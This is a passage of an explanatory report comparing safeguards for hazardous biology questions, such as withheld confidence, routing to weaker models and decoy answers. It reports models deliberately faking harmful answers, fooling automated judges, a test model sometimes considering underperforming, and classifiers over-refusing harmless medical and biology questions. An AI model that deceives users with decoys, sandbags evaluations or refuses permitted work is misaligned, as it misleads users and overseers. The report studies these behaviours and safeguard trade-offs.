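When a developer withholds a model's confidence, the attacker's loss also depends on what the developer shows instead. The developer could give answers with no statement of confidence, add the same hedge to every answer, or add the same assurance to every answer. The developer could also change the answers themselves, by passing questions to a weaker model or by giving decoys. The table compares these five policies for a user who can check the answers elsewhere.

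| Policy | What the user still learns | What defeats it | If users find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated confidence | The model's best answer | Asking again or asking another model | Little changes |
| Same hedge on every answer | The best answer, and that some answers are wrong | The same checks | They ignore the hedge |
| Same assurance on every answer | The best answer, with misleading confidence | The same checks | They ignore the assurance and check more |
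| Answers from a weaker model | A worse answer, with that model's own confidence | A stronger model elsewhere | They go elsewhere |
| Decoy answers | Little or nothing true about the critical detail | A test, a publication or a second model | They distrust every answer in the field |

### The same words on every answer

If an AI says nothing about its confidence, or attaches the same hedge or the same assurance to every answer, users get no information about which answers are right. Once they know the wording never changes, they have no reason to treat the three policies differently, so a developer could announce any of them without losing much.

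Until then, the fixed assurance would hinder attackers most, because people accept more errors from a model that sounds sure. This effect might not last after attackers catch the model in a confident mistake. The fixed assurance would also mislead honest users most, because the model would claim to be certain of its guesses.

Tests of Claude Mythos 5 suggest that a uniform tone hides errors only partly. Testers had to rederive quantities to find out which ones the model had invented, but Anthropic also reports that the model's estimates of the same quantity varied between sessions, so asking twice would have exposed some of the guesses. Biology testers repeatedly got the model to revise or retract overly optimistic plans. But it recovered poorly when they pointed out its errors, so challenging it could reveal a problem without producing a better answer.

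### Answers from a weaker model

Claude Fable 5 is a disclosed case of a developer giving weaker answers. At launch, Anthropic sent most questions about biology and chemistry to its next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the same arrangement and adds that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

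The gap between the models is fairly narrow on the Virology Capabilities Test, where Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, scored 56% and Opus 4.8 scored 47%. But Anthropic says Fable's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task, so the switch probably hinders an attacker more on a long project than on single questions. Anthropic also runs separate classifiers on all its recent leading models to block requests for harmful chemical and biological uses.

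The earlier example of a task that needs ten correct biology answers lets us compare weaker answers with withheld confidence. Suppose the strong model is wrong 14.8% of the time, as JEV was, and the weaker one 30% of the time. Suppose also that the two models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well, and that checking a wrong answer always corrects it.

| What the user gets | Success with no checks | Success with five checks |
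|---|---|---|
| Strong model, confidence shown | 20% | 86% |
| Strong model, confidence withheld | 20% | 45% |
| Weaker model, confidence shown | 3% | 70% |
| Weaker model, confidence withheld | 3% | 17% |

A user who can't check any answers does much better with the strong model, but a user who can make five checks does better with the weaker model and its confidence than with the strong model without its confidence. Withholding confidence can therefore hinder some attackers more than doubling the error rate does.

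This result depends on the user being able to correct errors. If the checks only show that an answer is wrong, success stays at 20% with the strong model and 3% with the weaker one, whether or not the user sees the confidence. An attacker working on an unfamiliar problem may well be unable to correct errors, and giving weaker answers would then be a more effective safeguard than hiding confidence.

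Users of Anthropic's own apps are notified of the switch, which gives them a reason to take the question elsewhere. Companies that build products on Anthropic's API can also turn on automatic switching, but the notice then goes to their software, and their customers may not learn of the switch unless the company passes the notice on.

Anthropic briefly tried to covertly weaken answers for work on rival AI systems, and users found out. The company had estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi argues that the number of people who worried about it mattered more than the share of traffic affected, because anyone who got an odd answer about machine learning could suspect sabotage. He thinks visibly switching models in ten times as many cases would have been less disruptive.

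Anthropic said it chose secrecy because users can test the limits of a visible safeguard. A visible safeguard therefore has to cover more requests, including more harmless ones. Openness burdens honest users too, but there would be less of a boundary to test if a developer withheld confidence throughout a whole field.

### Decoy answers

In its account of the study of novices using AI for biology, Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, argues that decoys, which are plausible but incorrect answers, might deter people more effectively than refusals, because people can easily recognise a refusal and find a way around it. The study didn't test this. Its participants could compare several models, which would have made a decoy from any one of them easier to notice.

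The most detailed evidence on decoys comes from Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*. They gave more than 80 models clearly harmful requests and asked each model to choose whether to refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving a fake answer. The instructions included an argument and an example for each choice.

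Some models faked often, while others, such as GPT-5 and Kimi K2, almost never did. Among Google's Gemini models, faking increased with size and with each generation. Grok 4 and Grok 3 Mini faked, but Grok 3 did not. Qwen3-32B faked 19.4% of the time when it reasoned first and 5.1% when it didn't, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B never faked when it reasoned first.

Panfilov and colleagues couldn't explain these differences. More capable models weren't reliably more likely to fake, and reasoning, a general tendency to lie and the final stage of training didn't account for the differences either. The rates also don't show how often models produce decoys in ordinary use, because the researchers offered faking as an option.

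They then told the models to give fake answers and scored the results with eight automated judges, programs that rate how harmful an answer is. On a 0-to-1 scale, the fakes averaged 0.95 for Kimi K2, 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.43 for the small Gemma 7B. More capable models generally produced more convincing fakes. Two of the judges were designed to distinguish accurate answers from merely compliant ones, but they also failed, even though one used GPT-5 mini.

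The paper also claims that non-experts can't recognise such fakes, but its evidence is an example, not an experiment with people. In the example, QwQ-32B described how to make two chemicals that don't exist. A novice might have believed it, but searching for the names would probably have raised doubts. A false number in an otherwise correct procedure would be harder to find.

Models can also fail to give a wrong answer when told to. In one test, researchers rewrote arithmetic problems that a model could solve, giving them criminal themes. When told to answer harmful questions incorrectly, QwQ-32B still got 85 of 170 right. A version trained to give wrong answers without being told to often treated the problems as ordinary arithmetic and answered truthfully. A developer that relied on decoys could therefore give some attackers correct answers, especially when a hazardous question looked harmless.

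Users who check answers can quickly detect crude decoys. If they expect 15% of answers to be wrong, the first two they check would both be wrong by chance only about 2% of the time. Subtler decoys work better. If the developer falsified one of the ten answers in the earlier task, a user with five random checks would succeed 22% of the time, compared with 45% if the developer only withheld confidence. A user who could check and correct all ten answers would still succeed.

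### Detecting a decoy from inside the model

Panfilov and colleagues also looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states, on 306 pairs of true statements. In each pair, one instruction told the model to be honest and the other to be dishonest.

In three models with about 32 billion parameters each, the probe flagged more than 99% of the fake answers to harmful requests and fewer than 5% of the answers to ordinary ones. This comparison alone can't show whether the probe was detecting dishonesty or harmful subject matter. The arithmetic test is better evidence, because all the problems had criminal themes and the researchers knew the right answers. The probe's F1 score, which is high only when it catches most deliberate errors and raises few false alarms, was 96 out of 100 for QwQ-32B and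 73 for Qwen3-32B, but only 8 for Qwen3-4B.

GPT-5 did about as well as the probe by reading the two larger models' written reasoning. A user who can see a model's reasoning may therefore be able to recognise a decoy, so the developer would have to hide the reasoning too. Someone running an open-weight model could also use a probe, but the probe failed on one model whose written reasoning didn't match its answers.

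The researchers also tested decoys against an automated attack designed to make Qwen3-32B comply with harmful requests. The attack appeared to succeed quickly, but the probe classified 96% of the seemingly harmful answers as fakes. Decoys could therefore waste attackers' time by making it hard to tell when an attack has worked.

Even so, Panfilov and colleagues advise developers not to encourage this behaviour. Attackers might adapt, which would leave developers with a false sense of security, and the dishonesty could spread to other subjects. Decoys also do more harm than other safeguards when they reach an honest user. The classifiers on Fable 5 initially flagged questions about lab results and symptoms. If they had triggered decoys instead of passing these questions to a weaker model, some patients could have received deliberately false medical information.

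### Safety tests become harder to interpret

Decoys can make a model look more dangerous than it is. An automated judge may count a fake answer as harmful, and an expert who recognises the error may not know whether the model withheld the right answer or could not produce it. Panfilov and colleagues cite tests by OpenAI and Anthropic in which automated scoring made errors because a model appeared to comply but gave a safe answer.

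SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark would have a similar problem. It measures whether models refuse, not how good their answers are, so a harmless decoy would count as a failure to refuse. SecureBio plans to add scores for answer quality.

Withheld confidence looks much like ordinary miscalibration, which makes a model's calibration harder to test. Developers can avoid this by giving evaluators a version without the safeguard, but such versions aren't always unrestricted. Anthropic noticed that the version of Mythos 5 it used for risk testing sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on hazardous biology tasks, although it judged the effect on its conclusions to be small.

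### What honest users lose

Most people who ask about hazardous subjects have legitimate reasons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Researchers doing this kind of work have as much need as an attacker to know which answers to doubt.

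In the earlier biology example, the signal was worth up to 7.1 per answer, where acting on a wrong answer meant a loss of 100. If the developer withheld the signal, an honest user with the same stakes would lose as much as an attacker. With 10,000 honest questions for every malicious one, honest users could lose up to 71,000 in total, as much as from acting on 710 wrong answers. The ratio is invented, and many users would lose less, but the example shows how much harm the policy might have to prevent. A small reduction in the chance of a mass-casualty attack could still justify the loss to honest users.

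Withholding would burden some honest users more than others. A specialist can often spot an implausible number or recalculate it, while a student or a patient may have only the model's tone to go on. Weaker answers could be worse than hidden confidence for people who can't check anything, because weaker answers contain more errors. Hidden confidence could be worse for people who can check only a few points, such as a clinician between appointments, because they need to know which ones to check.

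Honest professionals have an advantage over attackers with the same training because they can ask for help or order an independent test without fear of discovery. If this makes checking easy for them, withholding the AI's confidence will hinder them less than it hinders an attacker working in secret. Patients and students outside institutions benefit much less from this advantage.

### Narrower limits, disclosure and vetted users

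A developer could reduce these costs by withholding confidence only on questions with serious potential for misuse. BioTIER gives one possible way to draw the boundary. Fifteen experts with PhD-level training wrote 542 questions and sorted them into three groups:

- 249 about the most dangerous information, which models should refuse to give anyone.
- 149 about research with both legitimate and harmful uses, which models should answer only for verified researchers.
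- 144 about harmless biology, including topics close to the boundary, which models should answer for everyone.

If developers followed this scheme, withholding confidence would have little purpose. The public would get no answers in the first two groups, verified researchers would need full answers in the second, and nothing in the third needs protection. Withholding confidence instead suits a developer that answers some dual-use questions for everyone but wants to make the answers less useful to attackers.

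It takes time to work out precisely which requests to block. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and in August 2026 it reported that revised classifiers had cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so the company said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 still blocks some harmless requests, though fewer than Fable 5 did at launch.

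Suppressing confidence would need a similar classifier, but mistakes would do less damage, because a researcher whose harmless question triggered the classifier would still get the strong model's best answer. A developer could also tell users that the model doesn't show its confidence in a particular field. Honest users would then know to check its answers, but attackers would be more cautious too.

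Vetted users could see the model's full confidence. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program already gives professionals access to several Claude models with fewer restrictions on biology. A programme like this helps people whose employers can vouch for them, but it may be harder for students, independent researchers and scientists at small institutions to join, and patients would probably not qualify.

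### Refusal and vetted access as alternatives

Refusing to answer prevents much more misuse than withholding confidence, provided the refusals work and attackers have no other source. In the ten-answer task, 86 out of 100 attackers with five checks each would succeed if they could see the strong model's confidence. Withholding it would reduce that to 45. If refusals stopped 95 of the 100 and the other five got answers with confidence included, about four would succeed. Withholding confidence from those five would prevent only about two more successes.

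The additional benefit could be smaller still, because people who get past a refusal may be more skilled and better at checking answers. However, Panfilov and colleagues cite evidence that some methods of getting past safeguards make a model's answers worse, and more errors would make it more useful to know which answers to doubt.

Open-weight models reduce the benefit of both refusing attackers and withholding confidence. If all 100 attackers could use an open-weight model that showed its confidence and was as good as the weaker model in the earlier table, about 70 would succeed whether the strong model's developer refused them or withheld that model's confidence. SecureBio concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available.

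In Anthropic's cyber tests, Fable 5 made no progress on the tasks when its classifiers blocked responses, but the tests didn't include attempts to evade the classifiers. Testers in a public bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request. However, AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

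These results measure how well the safeguards block requests, but not how much help a determined person would still get. Trials with people don't measure this either, because neither the Scale AI and SecureBio study nor the large laboratory trial compared the same model with its safeguards on and off. The extra protection from withholding confidence can therefore still only be estimated by calculation.

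BioTIER suggests that refusals can become stricter without affecting harmless questions. Over three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30%, with no change in how it handled harmless ones. Nearly all of the 52 models tested answered nearly every harmless question, and even the most restrictive answered 75%. Where a developer can separate dangerous questions from harmless ones this precisely, refusal with vetted access protects more than suppression and has little effect on most honest users. Suppression is more useful for questions that a developer is unwilling to refuse, but those are also the questions on which honest users most often need to know how reliable an answer is.
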